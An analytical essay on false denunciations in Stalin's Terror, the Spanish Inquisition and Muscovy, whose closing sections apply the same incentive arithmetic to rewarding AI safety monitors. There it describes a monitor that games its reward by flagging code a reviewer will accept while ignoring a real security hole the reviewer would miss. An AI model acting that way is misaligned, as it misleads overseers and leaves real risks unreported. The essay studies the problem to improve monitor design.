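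Mass arrests could also spread without quotas. In the "national" operations of 1937 and 1938, against Poles, Germans, Latvians and other minorities whom Stalin suspected of helping foreign states, regional police chiefs could arrest as many people as they liked, though for most of the period they had to send lists of proposed sentences to Moscow for confirmation. By Jansen and Petrov's figures, these operations ended in 247,157 death sentences and 88,356 terms of imprisonment. Death sentences made up 74 percent of the total, compared with half under Order 00447. Quotas were therefore only part of the pressure on the police, who also knew that their superiors wanted more arrests and would not punish mistakes.

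### Where the names came from

Regional officials had only a few days in July to count their enemies, so they searched their files instead of waiting for citizens to denounce people. According to Gregory, the NKVD's files included internal passport records, criminal records, and card catalogues of people who had lost their party membership or their right to vote. In Moscow, Leningrad and Kiev, officials also kept lists of the relatives of former oppositionists.

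Many of these records came from earlier police work. Shearer describes how the police used the internal passport, which people needed to live in the major cities, to remove those they considered undesirable. In 1935 they detained close to 266,000 "socially harmful elements". This group could include people who begged, who lacked a residence permit, or who had no fixed job and some tie to criminals. People expelled from the cities often settled in the countryside, where the police later targeted them under Order 00447.

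In 1933 the panels that judged such people were still willing to release them. Over the last five months of that year, passport troikas in the Russian republic considered the cases of 24,369 people under arrest and freed nearly 17,000, so about 70 percent of the arrests failed even a very rough check. In 1937 the police went after many of the same groups, but the troikas had limits to fill.

Yakov Trifonov, a 55-year-old collective farmer with a withered arm, was one of the people the police already knew. In 1936 they had stopped him twice on the street in Moscow because he had no permit to live there. They needed no denunciation to arrest him in November 1937, when he came to visit relatives, and three days later a troika gave him five years as a "socially harmful element". In March 1938 the troika reopened the case and changed the sentence to death.

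*Stalin's Terror* (McLoughlin and McDermott, 2002), the source of this case, concludes that denunciations apparently played little part in the mass operations. It calls the usual method "arrest by questionnaire", because officers could pick out victims by the class origin or nationality recorded on official forms. The operations were also secret, so citizens could not know whom the police were looking for. The purge of party officials and managers, by contrast, took place partly in public, and colleagues accused one another at meetings before the arrests began.

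When the files were not enough, the police forced people to supply names. In the village of Pirochi, near Moscow, officers interrogated the chairman of the village council five times in two days and threatened him until he named families of kulak origin. He may have told the truth about their origins, but the officers then invented a "counter-revolutionary conspiracy" among these families. The troika sentenced all those arrested to death on 19 August 1937, and executioners shot them the next night.

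Interrogators also had to extract further names, because Yezhov had ordered them to uncover "all criminal ties" of each prisoner. One minor official signed a confession that she had plotted to kill Stalin with people she had never met.

Informants contributed too, but it is hard to say how much. Case files were supposed to include material from the police's agents, and Yezhov gave officers in Ukraine five days to check such material when they prepared their lists. In the Sumy region, informants helped build false cases, so an informant's report in a file did not always come before the decision to arrest.

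This evidence weakens any account of the Terror that centres on denouncers. McLoughlin and McDermott calculate that the kulak and national operations produced 82 percent of all political convictions in 1937 and 1938, and more than 90 percent of the death sentences. Voluntary accusations probably mattered most in the remaining 18 percent of convictions, which included those of the party members and managers who often appear in memoirs and in Goldman's study of Moscow factories.

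Some people may have been on the registers because of older denunciations. In 1930 local officials consulted committees of poorer peasants when choosing which kulaks to deport, so a neighbour's accusation that year could have got a man shot in 1937 without a new denunciation. Even so, the broad definition of an enemy and the pressure on the police explain more of the false cases of 1937 and 1938 than the rewards and fears of denouncers, which cannot explain most of them.

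### Who was misleading whom?

If police officers invented conspiracies, Stalin may have been acting on false information. Some historians have gone further and described him as a "weak dictator" who gave orders but depended on subordinates who lied to him. J. Arch Getty suggested that in 1937 Yezhov pushed certain investigations to advance an agenda that may have differed from Stalin's. James Harris has made the argument more generally.

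Harrison (2016), in *Fact and Fantasy in Soviet Records*, accepts that Stalin had no long-term plan for mass murder but denies that others must therefore have manipulated him into it. He argues that Stalin had stable aims, chiefly national power and his own security, and at some point chose mass killing as a means to them.

Harrison's main argument is that Stalin limited what the police were free to invent by letting investigators know in advance what they ought to find. In 1934, while they were still investigating a mutinous officer, Stalin wrote that the man was "of course (of course!), not alone" and must be a Polish-German or Japanese agent. An investigator who then reported a lone malcontent rather than a foreign spy ring would have been contradicting Stalin. Stalin also held that experienced conspirators leave no documents behind, so an investigator could not clear a suspect by pointing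 to the lack of evidence.

Harrison borrows the comedian Stephen Colbert's word "truthiness" for beliefs that people hold because they feel true, whatever the evidence. Investigators could use Stalin's beliefs to fill gaps in the facts, and during the Terror they could even put his beliefs ahead of the facts. But they were not allowed to invent anything that contradicted those beliefs.

A report that Mironov wrote in June 1937 fits this description. He claimed that monarchists and members of a banned socialist party were preparing an uprising in Siberia, on Japanese orders, to coincide with an invasion. He named the 208,400 kulaks exiled to the region as their likely recruits. Shearer notes that this closely matched Stalin's growing fear that enemies at home would revolt if war came. Earlier reports had treated such people mainly as a source of crime and disorder.

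But reports like Mironov's could also influence Moscow. On 28 June the Politburo set up a troika in Western Siberia to deal with an alleged rebel organisation of exiled kulaks, and within days Stalin extended the idea to the whole country. Ellman (2010), in *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447*, finds that the regions affected the decision to create troikas, the choice of target groups and the size of the limits, and calls their role "significant, but subordinate". This seems more accurate than saying either that Stalin was helpless or that the police merely obeyed.

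Some officers did deceive their superiors. By 1938 the operation was arresting many workers and collective farmers, the people in whose name the party ruled. McLoughlin and McDermott report that NKVD commanders in Ukraine made their subordinates falsify the statistics, recording these victims as former kulaks in Donetsk and as people associated with the tsarist order in Vinnytsia. Moscow received false figures, so Stalin could be firmly in charge of the operation and still be badly informed about whom it was killing. Harrison would predict this kind of falsification, because it made the victims look like the enemies Stalin had ordered the police to find.

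Stalin probably knew that the police were killing innocent people. Uspensky testified that Yezhov told the July conference that some innocent people would inevitably die. Two other sources quote Yezhov as saying that shooting an extra thousand people would be no great matter. Jansen and Petrov think he was repeating Stalin's words, though they infer this only from the style. Gregory and colleagues make the same assumption in a formal model, in which a poorly informed ruler knowingly kills harmless people to reach his enemies.

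Officers who raised doubts got no encouragement. When Mironov told Yezhov that the evidence against some party officials was unconvincing, Yezhov asked why he had not arrested them anyway and told him to act more boldly. Mironov also complained that the regional party secretary, Robert Eikhe, was ordering arrests without evidence, which would force the police to "create fictitious cases". Yezhov told him to follow Eikhe's instructions. These exchanges come from Mironov's testimony, and he had reason to shift blame to his superiors, but his account is consistent with what Yezhov wrote and did elsewhere.

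A directive from Stalin and Molotov in November 1938 was enough to stop the mass operations, which suggests that Stalin had not lost control of the police. In it, they blamed enemies who they said had infiltrated the NKVD and falsified evidence. Historians have good reason to be wary of the claim that the police deceived Stalin, because it was his own official explanation.

### Arrests among the generals

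The purge of the Red Army provides a test of whether the police were following up specific suspicions. In June 1937 a court condemned Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other commanders for a supposed military plot. If Stalin was reacting to a plot, real or imagined, the officers who had served with the accused should have been purged next.

For *The Anatomy of the Great Terror*, Zakharov and Sonin (2025) collected biographies of 1,844 officers who held ranks equivalent to general before 1937 and were alive when the main wave of arrests began. They counted an officer as a victim of the purge if he was executed, was sentenced to prison or died in custody before sentencing. More than half of the officers were victims by this definition, and at least 780 were executed. The researchers also had full service records for 1,404 of the officers, which they used to identify 6,749 pairs of an officer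 and his immediate superior.

They first worked out what different kinds of purge should look like. In their model, any general might lead a coup and recruit others through his connections. A ruler who knows who one of the plotters is does best to arrest the people around that plotter, so the arrests cluster. A ruler without this information does best to spread the arrests across the network and break up as many potential groups as possible.

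The actual arrests clustered only weakly among officers who had served together. The correlation between an officer's fate and that of his superiors or subordinates was at most 0.043, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Giving more weight to people who had served together longer raised it only to 0.057. Former subordinates of the commanders in the Tukhachevsky case were slightly more likely to be arrested during the case, but not afterwards.

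An officer's risk of arrest on a given day was about 28 percent higher if any of his present or past commanders had been arrested. The arrest of a subordinate made no detectable difference. An officer's own characteristics mattered far more. The estimated probability of falling victim to the purge was 90 percent for ethnic Latvians and 53 percent for ethnic Russians. Younger officers, higher-ranking officers and those who had visited Germany on official business were also at greater risk.

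Zakharov and Sonin conclude that Stalin purged preventively, removing types of officer who might one day be dangerous. Their result is also hard to reconcile with a purge that spread mainly through arrested officers naming their immediate superiors and subordinates. Accusations could still have spread in other ways, because a prisoner under torture could as easily name a friend from the military academy or a rival of equal rank, and the service records do not show those ties. Stalin also took a close personal interest in senior officers, so the generals may be a poor guide to how the police chose peasants or factory workers. But the police seem to have relied heavily on categories with both groups, and an accusation often served to justify an arrest they already had reason to make.

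## How many reports were false, and whether incentives made it worse

A Soviet conviction is almost no evidence that a report was true, because a troika would convict on a false report as readily as on a true one. A report therefore counts as false here only if somebody checked it and found it untrue, and the rate of false reports is only as reliable as the people who checked them.

Soviet officials checked many reports, but their findings do not give an overall rate of false reports for the Stalin years. The most useful figures on whether people lie more when they expect to benefit come from seventeenth-century Russia.

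### What Soviet officials checked

*Political Campaigns of the Stalin Period* (Kimerling, 2014) describes how officials dealt with complaints after the Second World War. Factories and institutions recorded complaints in special log books and had to investigate them by a deadline. The complainant was entitled to an answer, including whether the investigation had confirmed the facts. If the accused belonged to the Communist Party, party members discussed the matter at a meeting.

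The check could be thorough when little was at stake. In 1951 an employee of the party committee in Nytva, a town in the Urals, complained that a colleague's jealous wife had been harassing her for about three years. An instructor from the regional committee interviewed everyone involved and traced the trouble to gossip from the office cleaner, and the wife promised to stop.

The check was much less reliable during a political campaign. On 13 January 1953 the party newspaper *Pravda* accused a group of medical professors of being spies and murderers, in what became known as the Doctors' Plot. Three days later a regional newspaper attacked Moisei Sheiman for bringing his former employees to a house-building factory and covering their moving expenses. By 5 February the regional newspaper had announced that the facts were confirmed and Sheiman had received a severe reprimand. He may well have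 paid those expenses, but the newspaper had demanded action as part of a national hunt for hidden enemies, and a party committee that cleared him would have been taking a risk.

Even the number of denunciations is hard to establish from such records. Kimerling notes that *donos*, the Russian word for denunciation, had practically disappeared from official documents and that officials wrote "complaint" instead. A count of complaints therefore includes both accusations against supposed enemies and grievances about local services.

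*Denunciation in Modern European History, 1789-1989*, edited by Fitzpatrick and Gellately, includes Vladimir Kozlov's study of denunciations in Soviet police archives from 1944 to 1953 and how officials handled them. Historians can use these files to study how the police sorted reports after the mass operations ended, but not to estimate the share of false reports in 1937, when the police had much less reason to reject an accusation.

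The title of François-Xavier Nérard's history of Soviet denunciation, *Five Percent of Truth*, recalls a remark by Stalin in 1928 that criticism from ordinary people deserved a hearing even if only 5 or 10 percent of it was true. Nobody had measured the five percent, so it isn't evidence of how many reports were true. By Stalin's standard, an official had no reason to discourage someone whose reports were nearly always wrong.

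Kimerling, citing the historian Robert Conquest, describes cases that Ukrainian newspapers reported in 1938. One citizen of Kiev had informed on 69 people and another on 100. A communist in Odessa had denounced 230, and a party member in Poltava had denounced the entire local party organisation. Nobody could have had good evidence against so many people, so most of these accusations were probably false. But newspapers print such cases because they are unusual, and a few people like this could account for a large share of all false reports even if most denouncers wrote only once.

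After Stalin's death the state began to rehabilitate his victims, officially clearing their names, but this does not show how many reports were false either. A rehabilitation shows that the conviction was unjust, but not that anyone had denounced the victim, since many names came from files or interrogations. Scherbakova adds that many victims deliberately held on to the belief that a false denunciation had caused their arrest, because it was easier to blame a wicked person than the whole system. Memoirs are therefore likely to overstate the role of lying neighbours. Scherbakova was writing in 2001, when the archives on denunciation were still closed to historians.

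### The attack on slanderers in 1938

In January 1938 the Central Committee passed a resolution criticising local party organisations for expelling members wholesale. It blamed careerist denouncers, who had been supplying the party leadership with accusations.

The leadership probably had practical reasons. It was losing officials and managers it needed to expulsions, and regional leaders such as Postyshev were sacrificing their subordinates to prove their own vigilance. By blaming slanderers, the leadership could rein in the expulsions without admitting that it had asked for this vigilance.

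The new line offered some protection to party members but very little to anyone else. Weeks later, officials in the Gorky region asked to shoot another 3,000 people. Denunciations had played little part in the mass operations, so punishing slanderers would have saved few of their victims.

It is unclear whether people denounced each other less after the resolution, because Yezhov soon gave up collecting regular figures. Punishing some habitual denouncers may have made others more careful, but if so, the effect had worn off by around 1950, when there was a new wave of denunciations.

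After the mass operations stopped in November 1938, the police released some of the people they had arrested. This was the nearest thing to a general review, but it was a poor test of the original reports. The police had already shot hundreds of thousands of people, and the survivors' chances of release depended partly on whether their cases were still open and whether a relative had appealed. Officials also now had a motive to find mistakes, because the leadership was blaming Yezhov's men for the excesses. The share of prisoners released would therefore reflect this change of policy more than how often denouncers had lied.

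Later evidence suggests that the number of reports rose and fell with what the authorities wanted to hear. The party committee in Kungur, another town in the Urals, received 76 complaints in the first three months of 1952 and 103 in the same months of 1953, during the campaign against the doctors. The subject also changed, from local services to disorder in factories and institutions. Kimerling attributes this to people having a better chance of getting a result during a campaign. The extra complaints may have been less accurate than the usual ones, or people may have been reporting real problems that officials had previously ignored.

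The authorities could also find a use for a letter years after receiving it. In 1948 a doctor named Lydia Timashuk wrote to the head of the department that guarded Soviet leaders. She said that professors had misdiagnosed the Politburo member Andrei Zhdanov and that his electrocardiogram showed a heart attack. She got a talking-to and then a demotion. She wrote twice more, to a secretary of the Central Committee, and got no reply. Her letters stayed in an archive for four years until the authorities used them to launch the Doctors' Plot case. Timashuk may have been right about the heart attack, but the case treated a mistaken diagnosis as murder. The evidence in her letters was the same as in 1948, and the authorities used it because their needs had changed.

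### Two older sets of records

An ideal test of whether incentives make reports less accurate would compare people who expected a benefit with similar people who did not, under the same authorities. Bergemann found two historical settings that come close, and used them to compare the coercion model, which relies on threats and rewards, with the volunteer model.

Bergemann expects the two kinds of denouncer to choose different targets. People responding to the authorities want to appear helpful, so they are likely to name several people, whether or not they know them well, and to make the kind of accusation officials want. Volunteers want to harm a rival, usually just one, who is likely to live nearby, know them personally and have a similar position in life.

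The first setting is the Spanish Inquisition, which King Ferdinand and Queen Isabella set up to find conversos who secretly practised Judaism. Conversos were Jewish converts to Christianity and their descendants. The inquisitors travelled from village to village, and until 1500 they announced an Edict of Grace on arrival. Anyone who came forward within a set period, usually 30 days, and told everything they knew, including about other people, would avoid a trial and the risk of burning at the stake. Staying silent was dangerous because trials almost always ended in conviction. In Valencia, the tribunal convicted 99.4 percent of defendants between 1478 and 1530.

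The promise was largely worthless. In Valencia the inquisitors later tried 88 percent of the people who had cooperated under the edict, accusing them of having held something back. By 1500 this was common knowledge, and an Edict of Faith replaced the Edict of Grace. Inquisitors still urged people to denounce others but no longer offered protection in return. According to Bergemann, the Inquisition's other rules stayed the same, so denunciations before and after 1500 can be compared.

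The records come from the diocese of Soria and Burgo de Osma in north-central Spain, where notaries wrote down 554 complaints between 1486 and 1502. Bergemann left out 86 made by Jews, to whom the offer had not applied. That left 468, of which 171 date from before 1500 and 297 from 1500 or later.

The second setting is Muscovy, as Russia was then known, between 1613 and 1649. Tsar Mikhail Romanov extended an existing duty to report treasonous words or acts, which could include a drunken insult to the tsar, to all his subjects. The system was called the Sovereign's Word and Deed. Local officials had to open an inquiry whenever someone claimed to know of an offence. Reporting was technically compulsory, but people who kept quiet showed no fear of punishment, and those who reported got no reward. Bergemann therefore treats ordinary Muscovites as volunteers.

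Prisoners, by contrast, widely believed that valuable information could get them out of jail. People being arrested or beaten could also gain by shouting that they knew of treason, because officials stopped the beating while they looked into the claim. Bergemann excluded reports by nobles and a few from before Mikhail's reign, which left 234 denunciations by free people and 177 by prisoners, including 48 by people who were being arrested or beaten at the time.

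### What changed when people expected a benefit

The percentages below come from Bergemann's two sets of records. In each pair of columns, the first covers people who had something to gain from the authorities.

| | Soria, before 1500 | Soria, 1500–1502 | Muscovy, prisoners | Muscovy, free people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accused someone from the same village (Soria) or region (Muscovy) | 48% | 63% | 81% | 88% |
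| Accused someone they knew closely | 27% | 51% | – | – |
| Accused more than one person | 23% | 13% | 18% | 3% |
| Accused someone of Jewish practices | 46% | 27% | – | – |
| Accused someone already dead | 25% | 5% | – | – |
| Never named the accused | – | – | 32% | 7% |
| Officials judged the report false | – | – | 74% | 28% |

In Soria, when denouncers who had been offered protection accused someone from another village, the median distance was 96 kilometres, compared with 30 after the offer ended. They were also much more likely to accuse people of Jewish practices, the offence that interested the inquisitors most. Some also accused the dead. This gave them no advantage over a rival, but the inquisitors put dead people on trial and wanted to hear about them, so naming one was a way to look cooperative without directly harming a living person.

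Bergemann's reading is plausible, but other things had also changed in Soria. When the inquisitors first arrived, villagers had years of old stories to tell, many about people who had since died. By 1500 the notaries had written much of this down. Spain had also expelled its Jews in 1492, so conversos may have had less contact with Jewish neighbours and given people fewer Jewish customs to report. Only five denunciations survive from 1493 to 1499, too few to tell whether the pattern changed suddenly with the new edict or had been shifting for years.

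The Soria records contain only the first complaints, not the results of any investigation, so we can't use them to calculate what share were false. A man named Alvaro de Prado claimed at the time that false witnesses had sent more than 1,500 people in Castile to the stake, but he probably had no way to count them.

The files from Muscovy do include officials' conclusions. Officials judged 74 percent of prisoners' denunciations to be fabricated, compared with 28 percent of free people's. So at most 26 percent of prisoners' denunciations and 72 percent of free people's were true.

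The prisoners' behaviour also suggests that they were trying to get an important official's attention. Nearly a third of them claimed to know of treason but never said who had committed it, which makes no sense as an attack on an enemy. Forty-six percent of prisoners demanded to give their evidence to the tsar in person, compared with 6 percent of free denouncers. Officials generally ignored these demands, so the prisoners were responding to a benefit they hoped for but seldom received, like the Soviet citizens who denounced a neighbour to try to get a room.

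Some denouncers eventually admitted lying and explained why. Among prisoners, 65 percent said they had wanted something from the authorities, such as release or an end to a beating, and 2 percent said they had acted out of spite. Among free people, 18 percent gave each of these reasons. Many in both groups said they had been drunk or insane. Bergemann warns that none of these explanations is very reliable. Someone caught lying about treason would naturally choose the excuse most likely to reduce their punishment.

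### Whether the expected benefit caused the lies

The hope of release may not explain all of the 46-percentage-point gap, because prisoners were not a random sample of Muscovites. Bergemann accepts that people who had committed crimes may have been more willing to invent an accusation, and that this could affect the comparison of false-report rates more than it affects the other comparisons.

Prisoners also had less to lose than free people. Officials could jail a denouncer during the investigation and torture one who seemed to be holding something back, and the law code of 1649 had three articles on punishing false denouncers. These risks would have discouraged a free person with a weak story more than someone already in jail. The comparison therefore reflects both prisoners' greater hope of benefit and their smaller fear of punishment, and we can't separate the two using the records.

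The officials who judged the reports may also have been biased. They checked reports far better than a troika did in 1937, questioning the denouncer and the accused, sometimes together, and sending the results to Moscow. But they probably found it easier to disbelieve a prisoner than a respectable townsman. If they dismissed some true reports from prisoners and accepted some false ones from free people, the real gap between the two groups was smaller than the recorded one.

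Some of the prisoners' false reports also differed from ordinary false accusations because they named nobody. If officials counted every nameless report as false, excluding those reports would leave rates of false reports of about 62 percent for prisoners and 23 percent for free people, which is only a slightly smaller gap. The figures for falsehood also seem to rest on fewer cases than the others, because not every file includes a verdict. The statistical test that Bergemann reports implies roughly 200 verdicts rather than 411, but that is still enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for so large a difference.

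Bergemann's theory predicts many false reports under both models, because a frightened person and a spiteful one may each have nothing true to report. It does not predict which of them will lie more. He had not set out to show that incentives make reports less true, and the difference he found in the Muscovy data does not confirm a prediction.

Even so, the benefit prisoners expected probably caused a substantial part of the gap. Criminal character or a biased official might explain why prisoners' reports were so often judged false, but not why so many prisoners asked for the tsar or failed to name a culprit. Both habits are consistent with trying to get attention from higher authorities. We cannot calculate from these records how many fewer lies prisoners would have told if they had expected nothing in return.

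Officials rejected more than one in four reports from free people, even though free people had no official reward to hope for and risked jail or torture. Removing the reward would not have made Muscovite denunciations reliable. Any authority that acts on accusations gives people a way to hurt their enemies, and some will use it even at a risk to themselves.

Bergemann goes too far in treating false denunciations as evidence that denouncers were not sincere believers. A sincere person can be wrong, particularly about something as vague as disloyalty, and many committed Soviet communists were wrong about it. A report that a Muscovite official rejected might also have been an honest misunderstanding.

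### Which model fits the Soviet Union

Bergemann classes the Soviet Union as a coercive system and Nazi Germany as closer to a voluntary one. Germany had about one officer of the Gestapo, its secret police, for every 10,000 residents. The Soviet Union had one secret police officer for every 500, twenty times as many relative to its population. Bergemann argues that a large police force is needed to maintain threats and rewards, whereas volunteers come to the police unasked. In 1937 Germans made more than 17,000 denunciations for breaches of just one of the many laws they could report each other for breaking.

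The comparison is suggestive at best, and Bergemann acknowledges that the Soviet force must also have been larger for other reasons. In 1937 and 1938 its officers were searching files, beating prisoners and carrying out executions, which had little to do with encouraging citizens to write letters. Soviet denouncers also fit both models, since some acted out of fear of the authorities and others out of private grudges.

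Historians who have studied the Gestapo's investigations found that false denunciations were common in Nazi Germany too, even though reporting was voluntary, and that the authorities were dismayed by how readily Germans denounced one another. *Judge Thy Neighbor*, a Times Higher Education review of Bergemann's later book, which adds Nazi Germany to the two earlier cases, mentions former friends who reported each other for malicious gossip.

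A government that wants people to be afraid may accept many false reports. Bergemann separates controlling a population from identifying offenders accurately, and argues that false denunciations can help with control. When anyone might be reported at any time, people avoid saying anything that could be used against them. This may partly explain why Stalin's government was slow to punish slanderers and did so mainly when they began to damage the party itself.

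Democratic governments sometimes put up with false reports for a different reason. American telephone hotlines for terrorism tips receive many bad leads, some from people seeking asylum or revenge. The authorities keep the lines open because they think sorting through bad leads is better than missing an attack. This approach depends on having enough investigators to check the tips and on leaving them free to conclude that a tip is worthless.

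## Why paying for flags changes what is flagged

We can't tell from Muscovy's court files whether reporters were moved by the hope of a benefit or by a weaker fear of punishment, but simple arithmetic shows how each would affect a reporter who cared only about the payoff. Few people are that single-minded, though an AI monitor may come closer, because training pushes it towards whatever earns the highest reward.

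### When a flag pays

Suppose a monitor estimates that an output is unsafe with probability *p*. A correct flag earns it a reward *r*, and a false alarm costs it *c*. On average a flag then brings in *pr* − (1 − *p*)*c*, while silence brings in nothing. Flagging pays when

*p* > *c* / (*r* + *c*).

The fraction on the right is the monitor's threshold. If *r* and *c* are equal, the monitor does best to flag only outputs that are more likely to be unsafe than safe. If the penalty for a false alarm is a tenth of the reward for a correct flag, the threshold is about 9 percent. If there is no penalty for false alarms, the threshold is zero, and the monitor would flag almost everything because it can hardly ever be certain that an output is safe.

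The developer might also penalise misses. Let *m* now be the penalty for each miss, instead of the miss rate it stood for earlier. Silence costs the monitor *pm* on average, and the condition becomes

*p* > *c* / (*r* + *c* + *m*).

With *r* and *c* both at 1, a miss penalty of 8 lowers the threshold from 50 percent to 10.

Only the sum of *r* and *m* matters here, so a reward for catching something lowers the threshold as much as an equal penalty for missing it. A state encourages people to report weaker suspicions whether it pays them for each enemy reported or jails them for keeping quiet. The Soviet state relied mostly on punishing silence. Its law against false reports applied only to deliberate lies, so *c* was close to zero for anyone whose bad faith the authorities could not prove.

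A low threshold is sometimes right. If a miss does a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should want a flag whenever *p* is above about 1 percent. The reward causes trouble when the relative weights it gives misses and false alarms don't match the harm each does. A developer who does not penalize false alarms has almost certainly made this mistake, because somebody has to read them.

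All of this can happen even if the monitor estimates *p* correctly, because the reward changes only what the monitor does with its estimate. A developer could instead ask for the estimate itself and reward the monitor using a proper scoring rule, which on average gives the highest reward for reporting its actual estimate.

### A strict monitor and a lax one

In a hypothetical example, two monitors read the same 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe. The strict one flags 2 percent of the safe outputs and the lax one flags 20 percent.

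| | Strict | Lax |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs caught | 80 | 95 |
| False alarms | 198 | 1,980 |
| Precision | 28.8% | 4.6% |
| Score, at 1 per correct flag | 80 | 95 |
| Score, with a charge of 0.1 per false alarm | 60.2 | −103 |
| Unsafe outputs found if reviewers check 300 random flags | 80 | about 14 |

If the developer rewards only correct flags, the lax monitor scores higher, and training would favour it. A penalty of 0.1 per false alarm reverses the ranking, as would any penalty above about 0.0084, because the lax monitor raises 1,782 extra false alarms to catch 15 more unsafe outputs.

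Whether the strict monitor is better depends on what those 15 outputs would have done. If each could have caused a disaster, the developer should probably use the lax monitor and hire more reviewers.

Without more reviewers, the lax monitor's advantage disappears. The strict monitor raises 278 flags, so a team that can check 300 reviews them all and finds the 80 unsafe outputs among them. The lax monitor raises 2,075 flags, 95 of them on unsafe outputs. The same team can check only about one in seven of these flags, so it finds about 14 unsafe outputs.

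That result assumes each flag is only a yes or no, so all flags look alike and the reviewers pick among them at random. If the lax monitor also gave its estimate of *p* for each case, and the estimates were good, the reviewers could start with the most suspicious cases and might do about as well as with the strict monitor.

### Poor information and innocent victims

Precision is also at the centre of an economic model of Stalin's terror. Gregory and colleagues imagine a ruler who will be overthrown if the share of enemies in the population rises above some level. The police label each citizen as an enemy or as harmless, and the label is right with probability *ρ*. If *b* is the true share of enemies, the share of real enemies among the people labelled as enemies is

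*ρb* / [*ρb* + (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *b*)].

This is the precision formula again, with the miss rate and the false alarm rate both equal to 1 − *ρ*. If 1 percent of the population are enemies and the police are right 90 percent of the time, precision is 8.3 percent, so eleven of every twelve people labelled as enemies are harmless.

The ruler in the model knows this, but can't tell which of the twelve is the enemy. If *θ* is the share of enemies he can tolerate, he has to eliminate this fraction of the population:

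(*b* − *θ*) / (precision − *θ*).

In a hypothetical country of 10,000 citizens, 100 are enemies, and the ruler feels safe once enemies make up no more than 0.5 percent of those who remain. If the police are right 99 percent of the time, he has to kill about 101 people, half of them harmless. If they are right 90 percent of the time, he has to kill about 638, of whom 585 are harmless. Less accurate police make him kill more people because a smaller share of those killed are enemies.

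A ruler who minded killing harmless people would stop much earlier than the ruler in the model, for whom eliminating a harmless person is no worse than eliminating an enemy. Remarks by the Soviet leaders suggest they thought similarly. Yezhov told his officials that it was better for ten innocent people to suffer than for one spy to get away, which implies a threshold of one in eleven, or 9 percent. Stalin is quoted as saying that a purge achieved its goal even if only 5 percent of the dead were truly enemies. By that standard, a missed enemy is at least 19 times as bad as a dead innocent, and police with a precision of 8.3 percent would be doing well. These were slogans, and neither man is likely to have worked out the ratio.

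Gregory and colleagues argue that the share of innocent victims was higher in 1937 and 1938 than in the campaign against the kulaks in 1930. In 1930 the Politburo complained that officials were expropriating peasants of average wealth, and the OGPU checked tax documents when peasants claimed to be too poor to count as kulaks. During the Great Terror, relatives sent the state prosecutor 50,000 to 60,000 letters a month protesting that a prisoner was innocent, and no special commission investigated their claims.

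By 1937 the police had gathered much more information. They had an estimated 500,000 informants, and tens of millions of people carried internal passports that recorded their class and nationality. An official could recognise a kulak by his land and livestock, but the categories in Order 00447 were so vague that more information could not make them precise. Adding informants does not raise *ρ* if nobody can say what they should look for.

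The model has a weakness when applied to arrests. Suppose the police arrest people at random and convict those they label as enemies. The share convicted is then *ρb* + (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *b*), which is always below one half if, as the model assumes, enemies are a minority and the police are right more often than not. That is consistent with 1930, when about a third of the people arrested by the OGPU were executed or imprisoned, but not with the 85 percent of 1937, however bad the information was. The model fails for 1937 because the police were far from arresting at random and the tribunals were approving arrests instead of judging them.

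The model also assumes that the police wanted what Stalin wanted. So it can explain why a state would kill many innocent people even if no one was rewarded for false reports, but we can't use it to estimate how much worse the rewards made things.

### When the judge's agreement earns the reward

Before anyone can pay for correct flags, somebody has to decide which flags were correct. The monitor's reward then depends on that person's verdict, and *p* in the threshold formula has to give way to *q*, the probability that the judge will agree with the flag. If the judge accepts a correct flag with probability *a* and a mistaken one with probability *w*, then

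*q* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*w*.

With a perfect judge, *q* equals *p* and nothing changes. But if the judge accepts every flag, *q* is 1 for every output, so the monitor always gains by flagging. The size of the penalty for a false alarm makes no difference, because the penalty is never applied.

An NKVD officer in 1937 was in a similar position. Suppose he gained something from each conviction and lost something from each collapsed case, and his prisoners had an 85 percent chance of execution or imprisonment whether or not they were guilty. He would have gained on average by arresting people at random unless the loss was more than 5.7 times the gain. At the 1930 rate of one in three, a loss half as large as the gain would have been enough to remove that incentive. Officers were not paid by the conviction, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests why penalizing failed cases would have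 done little in 1937.

A reviewer who does check flags, but has blind spots, creates a different problem. Suppose the reward for an accepted flag equals the penalty for a rejected one, so that a monitor gains on average by flagging anything with more than a 50 percent chance of being accepted. The monitor finds a subtle security hole that the reviewer would recognise only 30 percent of the time, and a harmless but alarming-looking piece of code that would fool the reviewer 60 percent of the time. It maximises its expected reward by flagging the harmless code and ignoring the hole, even if it has analysed both correctly.

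Soviet investigators were under the same kind of pressure, because they had to find the conspiracy Stalin already believed in. Gregory and colleagues write that, in practice, an enemy of the people was whoever Stalin decided was one. The police were very accurate when measured against his decisions. A developer who measures a monitor's precision by how often reviewers accept its flags could be misled in the same way. To avoid this, the developer would need some cases whose right answer is known independently of the reviewers.

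### Fining banks for what they miss

For decades, American banks have faced penalties for missing money laundering but almost none for false alarms. A bank that notices a suspicious transaction must report it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The government can fine a bank that stays silent if the money turns out to be laundered, but nothing happens to a bank that reports an honest customer. Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, was one of the honest customers reported.

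Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built a formal model of this arrangement. The bank earns nothing for a correct report, and each report takes between half an hour and three hours of a compliance officer's time, by FinCEN's estimate. The bank should therefore report whenever *p* is greater than the cost of a report divided by the fine it expects for missing a real case. If a report costs $100 and the expected fine is $100,000 (both figures invented), the bank should report anything with more than a one in a thousand chance of being criminal. In the mid-2000s, three banks were fined between $24 million and $50 million each for failing to report.

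In the model, a bank facing very small fines doesn't monitor its customers. With moderate fines, it monitors them and reports only suspicious transactions. With very large fines, it monitors them but reports every transaction. A government that receives a report on every transaction knows no more about where to look than one that receives none, and it prosecutes money laundering at the same low rate. The country has also paid for the monitoring and paperwork, so very large fines leave it worse off than no fines.

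This happens because the bank can only file a report or not file one, just as the lax monitor can only flag or not flag, so the bank can't tell the government how suspicious it is of a transaction. Takáts's formula for the chance that a suspicious-looking transaction is really criminal is identical to the one Gregory and colleagues use for enemies of the state.

Takáts proposes smaller fines, together with a fee for each report so that false alarms cost the bank money. The fee matters most when reporting is very cheap compared with monitoring. No fine works on its own in that case, because one large enough to make the bank monitor its customers will also make it report all of them. The model also implies that fines should go down as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more, which already makes a bank that doesn't report more likely to be caught.

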